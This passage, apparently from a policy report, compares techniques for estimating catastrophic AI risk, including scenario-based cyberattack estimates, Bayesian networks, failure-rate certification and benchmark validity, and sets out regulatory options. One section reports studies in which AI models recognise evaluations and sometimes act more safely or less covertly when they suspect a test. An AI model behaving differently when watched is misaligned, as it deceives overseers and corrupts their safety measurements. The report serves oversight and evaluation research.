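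Wisakanto and colleagues object that one failed claim can invalidate a whole safety case. This is not a strong reason to prefer another technique, since a false assumption can undermine any analysis, and a safety case at least puts the assumption in writing, where a reviewer can find it. Their more serious objection is that a developer that has to build a convincing argument may define the setting too narrowly. For example, it might argue that a chatbot is safe without tools when customers will connect the model to their email and bank accounts.

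Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case covers more than the model. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the UK AI Security Institute is researching cases that include evidence about the deployment, the potential harms and the AI company's organisation. This would help, but the developer still chooses which claims to include. Murray and colleagues suggest using a separate analysis of risk scenarios to support the claim that the developer has found all the key hazards.

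A safety case lets a regulator see what the developer's confidence depends on and challenge the weakest claim, which in the example is probably the third. It usually doesn't include an estimate of harm that the regulator can compare with a numerical limit. Cases from two developers may also be hard to compare, because they can rest on different claims.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted the technique that nuclear regulators came to accept. An AI model has no pumps or valves to examine, so the assessor considers four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect.

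The assessor takes one aspect at a time, supposes it reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For example, a model with expert knowledge of viruses may become much more dangerous if it can also order laboratory supplies. The assessor looks for harm from an AI system failing at something people want it to do, and also for harm from a system succeeding at something they do not want. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly catch the failures.

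Next, the assessor traces the path from each hazard to its effects on people, society or the environment, and places its likelihood and severity in broad bands. Murray and colleagues report that the suggested formula for likelihood multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.04, the result is

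0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002, or one in 500.

The assessor would record only the band this falls into, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100, along with the evidence and assumptions. The workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Like the cells of a risk matrix, the bands can group very different risks together. If each band spans a factor of ten, two risks with the same rating can differ up to a hundredfold in expected damage.

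Wisakanto and colleagues reply that an exact probability is unrealistic when little or no failure data exist. They deliberately favour breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good defence of the technique as a way to find neglected hazards. But Murray and colleagues warn that the method produces a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Two assessors who cannot analyse them all may choose different ones.

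The documents show a regulator which hazards the assessor considered and why each received its rating, but not whether a risk is just above or below a limit inside a band.

### Scenario-based estimation

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, estimate annual harm directly. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues present this method and Bayesian networks as the two main approaches in the small literature on modelling AI risk.

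The analyst picks a scenario, such as criminals attacking small firms with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays), and lists the steps that all have to succeed. The expected harm per year is then

attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per success,

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the steps before it did. The analyst estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might attract new attackers as well as help existing ones work faster. If attackers can try two independent ways of completing a step, with chances of 30% and 20%, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

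#### A worked example

Take an invented scenario with four steps. Without AI, attackers make 200 attempts a year, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and each successful attack causes $1 million in damage:

200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 million = $12 million a year.

An analyst judges that a new AI model would raise the number of attempts to 300 and the probability of the second step to 0.6:

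300 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 million = $27 million a year.

A second analyst uses the same technique and the same scenario, but expects 1,000 attempts and a probability of 0.8 for the second step:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 million = $120 million a year.

If the limit is $100 million, the model passes under the first analysis and fails under the second, even though both analysts applied the technique correctly. A regulator that accepted the technique without rules for its inputs would have to accept both results.

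But the regulator can see where the analysts disagree and calculate how much a safeguard would reduce the expected damage, neither of which a capability threshold allows. The analysts' estimates differ by a factor of 3.3 for the number of attempts and only 1.3 for the second step, so evidence about the number of attempts would do the most to settle the dispute. In the first analysis, a safeguard that brought the second step back down to 0.4 would reduce the expected damage from $27 million to $18 million.

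#### Where the numbers come from

To estimate the baseline without AI, analysts use incident reports and historical frequencies, and ask a specialist to review the result. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would catch errors by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.

There is hardly any data on how much AI changes these numbers, so the analysts ask experts, using benchmarks as a reference point. They take about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask, for each one, what the probability of a step would be if that task were the hardest the AI model could reliably solve. An analyst can then test a new model on the benchmark and look up the corresponding estimates. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also relied on expert judgement for lack of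 historical precedents, but anticipated that evaluations and studies of real users would eventually inform the numbers more directly.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. The analysts turn each final answer into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that suits uncertain probabilities. If an expert's best guess is 0.6, with about 90% confidence in a range of 0.4 to 0.8, a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 7 fits well because it peaks at 0.6 and has about 90% of its area within that range.

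Numbers of attempts and amounts of damage can exceed 1, so the analysts stretch the curve between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*. The mean of this version, known as a PERT distribution, is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the peak. If the curve for attempts runs from 200 to 1,000 and peaks at 300, the mean is

(200 + 4 × 300 + 1,000)/6 = 400.

The mean is higher than the best guess because the number could turn out far above 300 but not far below it. Using 400 in the first analyst's calculation would raise the expected damage from $27 million to $36 million.

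A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. It draws one value at random from each, calculates the annual harm, and repeats this many times. Each round uses a single expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic throughout. The result is a range of possible values for expected damage with probabilities attached, such as a 10% chance that it exceeds $100 million. This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare catastrophes.

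### The study of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which other researchers cite as Barrett et al., applies the method most fully. It covers nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to theft of secrets by state agencies. For the steps in each scenario, it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. It measures all harm in dollars.

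#### Benchmarks and experts

The researchers considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for a model to detect, exploit or patch. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, so for steps such as phishing the experts had to infer this ability from technical tasks.

The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the state of the art in October 2025, for which the researchers used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The first level is already out of date because AI has advanced rapidly since October 2025.

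The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

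#### Findings

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. A model that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the attackers' skill and the increase in harm, and no single factor that explained most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, while in others it mainly made them more successful or damaging.

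Expected harm fell at the first level in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers suspect that the estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Under the PERT formula, if the range for attempts shrinks from 200–1,000 to 250–400 and the best guess stays at 300, the mean falls from 400 to 308, even though nobody has concluded that attackers will try less often.

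Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms, so their results can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so halving three of them reduces the total to one eighth. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

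The humans were not necessarily right. They disagreed widely about quantities, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert apparently didn't notice that their estimate for a world with AI was only a third of the baseline. But the results for eight of the nine scenarios depend on a kind of estimator that differed greatly from people in the only scenario where the researchers tried both.

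#### How far to trust the results

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should make harder first. In response to the charge that such figures are merely guesses, they argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If an analyst predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing changes, others can see that the prediction was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute.

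This is a sound argument for publishing the estimates, but it does not justify relying on them to decide whether a model meets a limit. Some of the study's assumptions also bias the total in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. The study assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve their methods in response, both of which could make the estimate too high. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and the possibility that a higher success rate attracts more attackers, which could make the estimate too low.

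A regulator can use the method to see which assumptions a verdict depends on and what a safeguard would achieve under those assumptions. The study does not estimate total cyber risk, because its nine example scenarios do not cover every kind of attack.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to turn vague thresholds into something analysts can monitor as evidence arrives. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probability of another. Murray and colleagues also use one, but mainly to organise the multiplication of steps. Jackson and colleagues would include more kinds of evidence, such as test results, crime reports and the state of defences.

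Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that an AI model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, the chance that phishing losses double is 60%, and if it cannot, 10%. The overall chance that losses double is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%.

If new tests raise the first probability to 90%, the result becomes

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%.

The analyst can also reason backwards, from losses to the model's ability. If losses double before anyone has run the new tests, the probability that the model writes as well as an expert rises from 30% to 72% (0.18/0.25). In a full network, software would update many connected variables in this way and calculate the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

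The network can combine expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a certain number of cases. An expert's opinion that 30% of attacks succeed might count as 20 imaginary attacks, six of them successful. If 80 real attacks include eight successes, the combined estimate is 14 out of 100, or 14%. With no real attacks, the estimate would stay at 30%, so the weight given to the expert matters most when data are scarce.

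Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, for which some evidence exists. They cite an experiment in which fully automated, personalised emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. They also report that observed phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. The experiment could inform a node for message quality. The rise in attacks is harder to use because it began before language models were widely available and has other possible causes.

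Jackson and colleagues concede that there may be too little data to fill a complex network, and that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell products. Someone would also have to keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods. They reply that analysts have used Bayesian networks for ship collisions and industrial accidents, where disasters are also rare, and that the technique does not require a record of past catastrophes. This shows that a network can produce an answer from little data, but not that the answer will be accurate. The comparison is also imperfect, since ships change much more slowly than AI models.

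Even so, a regulator could use a network to find out which new capability would be most likely to push a risk over the threshold, or which defence would reduce the risk most. The regulator would still have to define "intolerable" some other way, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal challenge rather than a statistical one.

### What companies use

Companies mostly rely on the simplest of the five techniques. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a comparison of company frameworks from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic, Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI all defined cyber thresholds by what a model can do. Meta started from harmful outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible. xAI relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests and had not yet set a cyber threshold.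 Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but did not set a threshold either.

Some of these companies included numbers in their thresholds, such as Magic's tenfold reduction in cost, but the thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to build safety cases into their research and governance.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is in effect an inability argument. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices for advanced AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it.

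The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to model and estimate each systemic risk. Signatories then compare the result with risk tiers they defined in advance, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. But these tiers must be based on model capabilities, and each company decides which level is acceptable. A company could therefore estimate the harm in dollars or deaths and still base its final decision on a capability threshold.

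Outsiders may not find out how a company estimated risk. CSET notes that signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. The AI Office receives more detail, so it can more easily tell than independent researchers whether two companies that report the same level of risk used the same technique.

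## Why the proposed techniques are hard to validate

Two companies could use the same technique, reach the same estimate, and both be wrong, so a regulator such as the AI Office needs evidence that a technique is valid before accepting it. No such evidence exists yet for techniques that estimate the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and experts disagree about these techniques for four reasons.

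| Cause of disagreement | Example from estimating damage by cyberattacks | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Nobody knows how many attackers already use AI | Better records and experiments |
| Disputed concepts | Some analysts compare a new model with older models, others with a world without AI | An agreed definition |
| Fast change | Last year's measurements describe last year's models | Faster studies, or methods that work for several generations of models |
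| Differing values | One person would tolerate $100 million of damage a year, another only $10 million | A political decision |

Missing data is the most basic obstacle to validating techniques for analyzing catastrophic risks, because the events that would provide the data have not happened. But a regulator who treats every dispute as a shortage of data may wait years for a study to answer a question that only a legislature can answer.

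### Forecasts of events that have never happened

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Suppose instead that one analyst puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Five years then pass without one. The probability of this was

0.99<sup>5</sup> = 95.1% according to the first analyst, and

0.9999<sup>5</sup> = 99.95% according to the second.

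Five years without a catastrophe were likely under both estimates, so the result barely favours either. About 300 such years would have to pass, with the risk unchanged throughout, before the higher estimate looked implausible by the usual statistical standard of 5%. If the higher estimate persuaded companies to add safeguards, the years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence, because the safeguards might have prevented one.

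Validating a risk model requires comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid. Jackson and colleagues describe this dilemma in their account of a workshop with 22 experts.

Smaller incidents are only a partial substitute. Workshop participants pointed out that developers may publicise their successes and not their failures, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. It is also becoming harder to observe what attackers could do without AI, because they are adopting it for routine work. Analysts may have to recruit volunteers and measure the difference AI makes in an experiment.

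### What the 22 experts agreed on

The workshop focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways people could lose control of AI. People who developed scenario-based estimation, Bayesian networks for risk thresholds and probabilistic risk assessment for AI helped write the paper. Their admission that validation is among the least developed parts of the field is therefore more convincing than the same criticism from a rival.

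| Subject | Broad agreement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tests should fit particular risk scenarios | How to turn a score into a probability of harm |
| Structure | For many questions, analysts should trace the steps from hazard to harm, and should expect to need several risk models | Which kind of diagram suits which risk, and how much detail it needs |
| Experts | They need to understand both the subject and AI | Whether skilled forecasters or simulated experts can replace them |
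| Updates | New evidence should trigger them, not only the calendar | How often they are needed |
| Validation | Partial checks are worth pursuing | What standard of validation is sufficient |

The participants agreed mostly on procedure. A regulator could require a company to trace the steps from hazard to harm, but the participants did not agree on what would show that the resulting number was right.

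### Inputs that rise and fall together

One technical problem is that the inputs to a risk model are often correlated. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. An analyst would have to examine 10 pairs of inputs in a model with five inputs, and 45 pairs in a model with ten. Most current risk models avoid the need for this work by assuming that the inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

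Suppose an attack has four steps, and analysts do not yet know how well a new AI model performs them. Each step has a 20% chance of success if the model is weak at it and an 80% chance if the model is strong, and both are equally likely. The average for each step is 50%. If strength at one step is unrelated to strength at the others, the expected chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5<sup>4</sup> = 6%.

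If the model is either strong at everything or weak at everything, it is

(0.2<sup>4</sup> + 0.8<sup>4</sup>) / 2 = 21%.

Assuming independence would make the risk look less than a third as large as it is, even though every individual estimate was correct. Murray and colleagues' simulation captures part of this effect because each round takes all its values from one expert, but it cannot capture a correlation that none of the experts considered.

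Modeling correlations explicitly also requires estimating each one from the same scarce data. Workshop participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with so little data, since it can create a false sense of accuracy. But a simple model may omit the path that matters most. Experts who agree on the facts can still disagree about which error is worse.

### Testing one part of a risk model

Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a risk model when nobody can validate the whole. If analysts have estimated that an AI model raises the success rate of one step from 40% to 60%, researchers can test that estimate by giving the task to two randomly chosen groups of novices, one with the AI model and one without.

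In a trial with 50 people in each group, suppose 20 succeed without the AI model and 30 succeed with it. The result matches the estimate exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points. The AI model might make almost no difference, or it might nearly double the success rate. A larger trial would narrow this range, but it still wouldn't measure how many people will attempt the attack, and analysts can disagree much more about that input. Researchers can most easily validate the inputs they can reproduce in a laboratory, which may not be the ones that matter most.

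Analysts can also check a risk model's internal consistency. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input and see how much the result changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. They can also calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs by how much each contributes. They then see whether the inputs' order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These checks help analysts decide where to collect data. But a kettle calculation could pass both checks even if it wrongly treats the child's pull and the scalding water as independent.

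### What failure-free tests can prove

Direct testing of an AI system avoids some of these problems because testers can count failures instead of asking experts to estimate them. But even a perfect test record is weaker evidence than it might seem.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance at 5%:

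(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, so *pn* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

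The rule also depends on four assumptions:

- the trials are independent;
- the probability of failure stays the same;
- the trials are a random sample of the system's real use;
- the testers notice every failure.

Deliberate misuse violates the assumption about real use because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1 in 10,000 variations of a forbidden request. An ordinary user would almost never see a failure. An attacker with a program that tries 50,000 random variations has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then share it. The regulator would therefore learn little about the risk of misuse from the 30,000 trials, even though they measured the failure rate correctly.

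Trials also stop being representative when a system's use changes, for example if customers used a chatbot to draft letters during testing and later connect it to their bank accounts. An update to the model can also change the failure rate, so the tester may have to start counting again. A developer cannot save effort by generating 30,000 trials from 100 basic questions, because answers to near-identical questions are not independent.

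The rule of three works best for a system with a narrow task and stable conditions, such as software that reads postcodes. It is much less useful for a general-purpose model that strangers may try to misuse.

### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate, based on statistical tests, that regulators could require before a high-risk system goes on sale. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then test whether the system stays within that limit.

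For a car's automatic braking system, the developer starts with images in which the software correctly detects a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to each image, such as glare or scratches on the lens, and records how close the software comes to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can use it to calculate how often the software would fail. It averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system receives a certificate only if the total is within the authority's limit.

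Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, the proposal separates the political choice of a limit from the measurement. Testers do not need access to the software's internals, and others can repeat the test. There is also some evidence that the measurement works. Levy and Perl report that, on small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took minutes instead of hours.

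Their braking example uses a much stricter limit, borrowed from aviation, of one failure in a billion operating hours. They observe that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind the margin for sampling error, but they do not give the result. Even if the limit applied to each image and the measured failure rate were zero, 99% confidence would require

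ln(100) / (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images.

A computer that tested a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. With a limit of 1%, the same formula requires only about 23,000 images, so the method is practical for moderate limits but not for the one in the example. Counting failures directly is more efficient when failures are very rare, but it would still require testing about 4.6 billion images without a single failure.

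Accuracy is also a problem. In a test on text with typing errors, the method estimated that a language model would be robust in 94.44% of cases, and the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate was close, but its error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. Language models' scores often don't follow a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee. Random changes can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. The certificate does not cover malicious attacks or conditions outside the tested range, and the braking example is a proof of concept that did not certify a real system. The method could become useful for components with a narrow task, once researchers have tried it on real products. It would not resolve the dispute about catastrophic misuse, because it excludes attackers.

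### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Techniques for advanced AI depend heavily on benchmarks, so an error in a benchmark carries over into the risk estimate. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that safety benchmarks were still immature and covered only some of the relevant risks. Benchmarks for cyberattacks were fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Companies also lacked common standards for running safety benchmarks.

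METR's "time horizon" is among the most closely studied measures of AI capability. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator that had set a 24-hour threshold could not have determined from this result whether the model had crossed it.

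The interval was so wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks, and few long ones remained to test its limits. The human times were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its expanded set. It has since introduced harder tasks, but a benchmark will need replacing whenever models can do most of its tasks.

Two reanalyses show which conclusions are more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's study, varied the assumptions about human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally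 difficult for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that range. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The benchmark is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but it is weaker evidence of exactly what a given model can do, which is what capability thresholds depend on.

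### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark can also mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and there is now strong evidence that they can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

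The study measured whether models could recognize a test when researchers asked them. A model might not consider the question unless asked, or might notice a test and behave no differently. Li and colleagues also could not rule out that models had answered dishonestly.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control simulated robots, examined the models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks and found no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did act unsafely less often when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, in 24% of those episodes compared with 39% of the others. But an obvious hazard could explain this difference by making a model both more cautious and more likely to suspect a test.

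Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative than such comparisons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

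These results suggest that test awareness changes the behaviour of some models in some tests, by an amount that nobody can yet predict. Evaluators cannot rule out test awareness by reading a model's reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

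The resulting error could grow as models improve. Suppose recognising a test really does reduce unsafe behaviour from 39% to 24%. If a model recognises one test in five, testers will measure an unsafe rate of 36%, close to the true 39%. If it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 25.5%, while the rate in real use is still 39%. Running more trials would not help, because the trials would no longer represent real use.

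### How fast standards and AI change

Any validated result applies to the models that researchers studied, so it matters how long agreement takes. CEN-CENELEC began work on prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, in April 2024. The enquiry draft is dated May 2026, and the standards catalogue shows that it reached that stage almost 15 months late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from METR, found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double three times, an eightfold increase, between the start of the enquiry and the standard's planned publication in March 2027.

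The pace has changed. Vanschoren cited a doubling time of about seven months in 2025, so a committee that planned its revisions around this figure would have expected roughly a threefold increase over the same period.

Despite this comparison, the standard could still be current when it appears. METR measures mostly software tasks, whereas prEN 18228 covers systems such as hiring tools, and its process does not depend on how long a task a model can complete. A standard that named a particular benchmark and pass mark would become outdated much faster. Vanschoren suggests that authorities review safety benchmarks every six months, but at the current rate task length would more than triple between reviews.

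The speed of AI progress is therefore a good argument against writing today's tests into a document that is slow to revise, but a much weaker one against agreeing on how to run tests, combine evidence and report uncertainty, because those methods can outlast a generation of models.

### Agreement before full validation

Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models can be useful before anyone has validated them fully, because some decisions do not require an accurate total. Two risk models might disagree about the annual damage from cyberattacks but agree on which safeguard would prevent the most. In this invented example, they rank three safeguards in the same order:

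| | First risk model | Second risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without safeguards | $27 million | $120 million |
| Prevented by safeguard A | $9 million | $40 million |
| Prevented by safeguard B | $5 million | $25 million |
| Prevented by safeguard C | $2 million | $6 million |

If all three safeguards cost the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose A under either model. But if A costs $15 million, it is worth buying only under the second model. The ranking also doesn't establish whether the remaining damage is acceptable.

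Agreement between risk models, like agreement between experts, is more convincing when the models do not share sources or assumptions. Weather forecasters also give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, but risk models for AI catastrophes have no such record.

Experts could also agree on how companies report test results. Workshop participants saw better reporting standards as a useful near-term step. If every company stated which version of a model it tested, with what tools and for how many attempts, outsiders could compare results without first agreeing on what those results imply about harm.

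A third possibility is that estimates may be best treated as lower bounds, because analysts can model only some of the ways in which AI could cause harm. Suppose the limit on harm is $100 million a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to $150 million, the system exceeds the limit whatever the analysts have left out, but if they add up to $60 million, the analysts cannot conclude that the system is safe. This reasoning requires that the estimates for the modelled scenarios are not too high, which is uncertain when analysts assume, for example, that defenders never adapt. A well-supported lower bound can justify restricting a system, but approving a system requires an upper bound, and no current technique provides an upper bound for catastrophic misuse that experts trust.

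## What regulators and companies can do without an agreed technique

Regulators cannot wait for an upper bound that experts trust, because providers of models with systemic risk have had to assess those models since August 2025. In the meantime, regulators can use one or more of seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it assumes | Who has to prove what | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a documented process only | Careful steps lead to sound estimates | The authority must show that the analysis was poor | Complete paperwork surrounds a bad estimate |
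| Let each company justify its own technique | The authority can judge an unfamiliar method | The company must show that its technique is adequate | Nobody has the staff to check a plausible argument |
| Require several techniques and an explanation of any disagreement | The techniques make different mistakes | The company must explain the gap | All the techniques share a faulty input |
| Standardise reporting before methods | Outsiders will study the reports | The company must disclose, and the authority must show that the risk is too high | The figures are comparable but nobody knows what they imply |
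| Set conservative limits | Someone knows roughly how wrong the estimates could be | The company must show that it is well below the limit | The margin is too small, or it blocks safe products |
| Use outside reviewers | Reviewers have skill, access and independence | The company must convince the reviewers | The company picks the reviewers and controls what they see |
| Prescribe a provisional technique with an expiry date | The authority can choose better than companies would | The authority must prove a breach by a company that used the technique | The authority renews a weak technique out of habit |

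A regulator that requires several techniques has to decide in advance how to combine their results. Suppose three techniques put the expected damage from a model's use in cyberattacks at $20 million, $35 million and $150 million a year, and the limit is $100 million. The model passes if the regulator uses the average, $68 million, but fails if it uses the highest estimate. A company that chose the rule after seeing the results could pick one that its model passes. The reason the estimates differ may be more useful than the estimates themselves. If only the $150 million estimate accounts for new attackers, the regulator knows to investigate that assumption next.

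Conservative limits can reward companies for collecting evidence. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a regulator might reduce the $100 million limit to $10 million. A model with an estimate of $20 million would then fail. If the company showed that the estimate was at most three times too low, the limit would rise to about $33 million and the model would pass. For catastrophic misuse, however, nobody knows by what factor to reduce the limit.

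Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where thresholds are unknown, standards could require staged release, in which a company gives a system to a few users first and watches for signs of harm. This works for common harms but can miss rare ones. If 1,000 early users cause no incident, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about three in 1,000 users would cause one, whereas a catastrophe might need only one user in a million. Staged release is also useless once a company has published a model's weights, because the company cannot take them back.

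The NRC's nuclear guides for trial use are a precedent for accepting a technique provisionally. An expiry date adds pressure to improve the technique only if the legal protection actually ends on that date, because companies would then have to justify their own techniques again and would have a reason to help test a replacement. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold during a one-year term. The regulator could therefore also end the term early if a new model were much more capable than those on which researchers had tested the technique.

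### The argument against early standardisation

Critics of early standardisation can argue that today's techniques are weak and that a standard is hard to change once it names a technique. They can also argue that companies protected by the standard will stop looking for better techniques, and that established companies will benefit because they help write the rules and can afford to follow them.

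It is hard to dispute that the techniques for analyzing catastrophic risks are weak. How hard a standard is to change depends on its form. A European standard takes years to revise, but a regulator can put an expiry date in its own guidance or, like the NRC, accept a standard with exceptions.

Whether companies stop looking for better techniques depends on what they gain by following the standard. If a presumption of conformity covered one named technique, further research would cost money and bring no legal benefit. A reporting standard would give companies much less protection, because following it would not establish that their technique was good enough.

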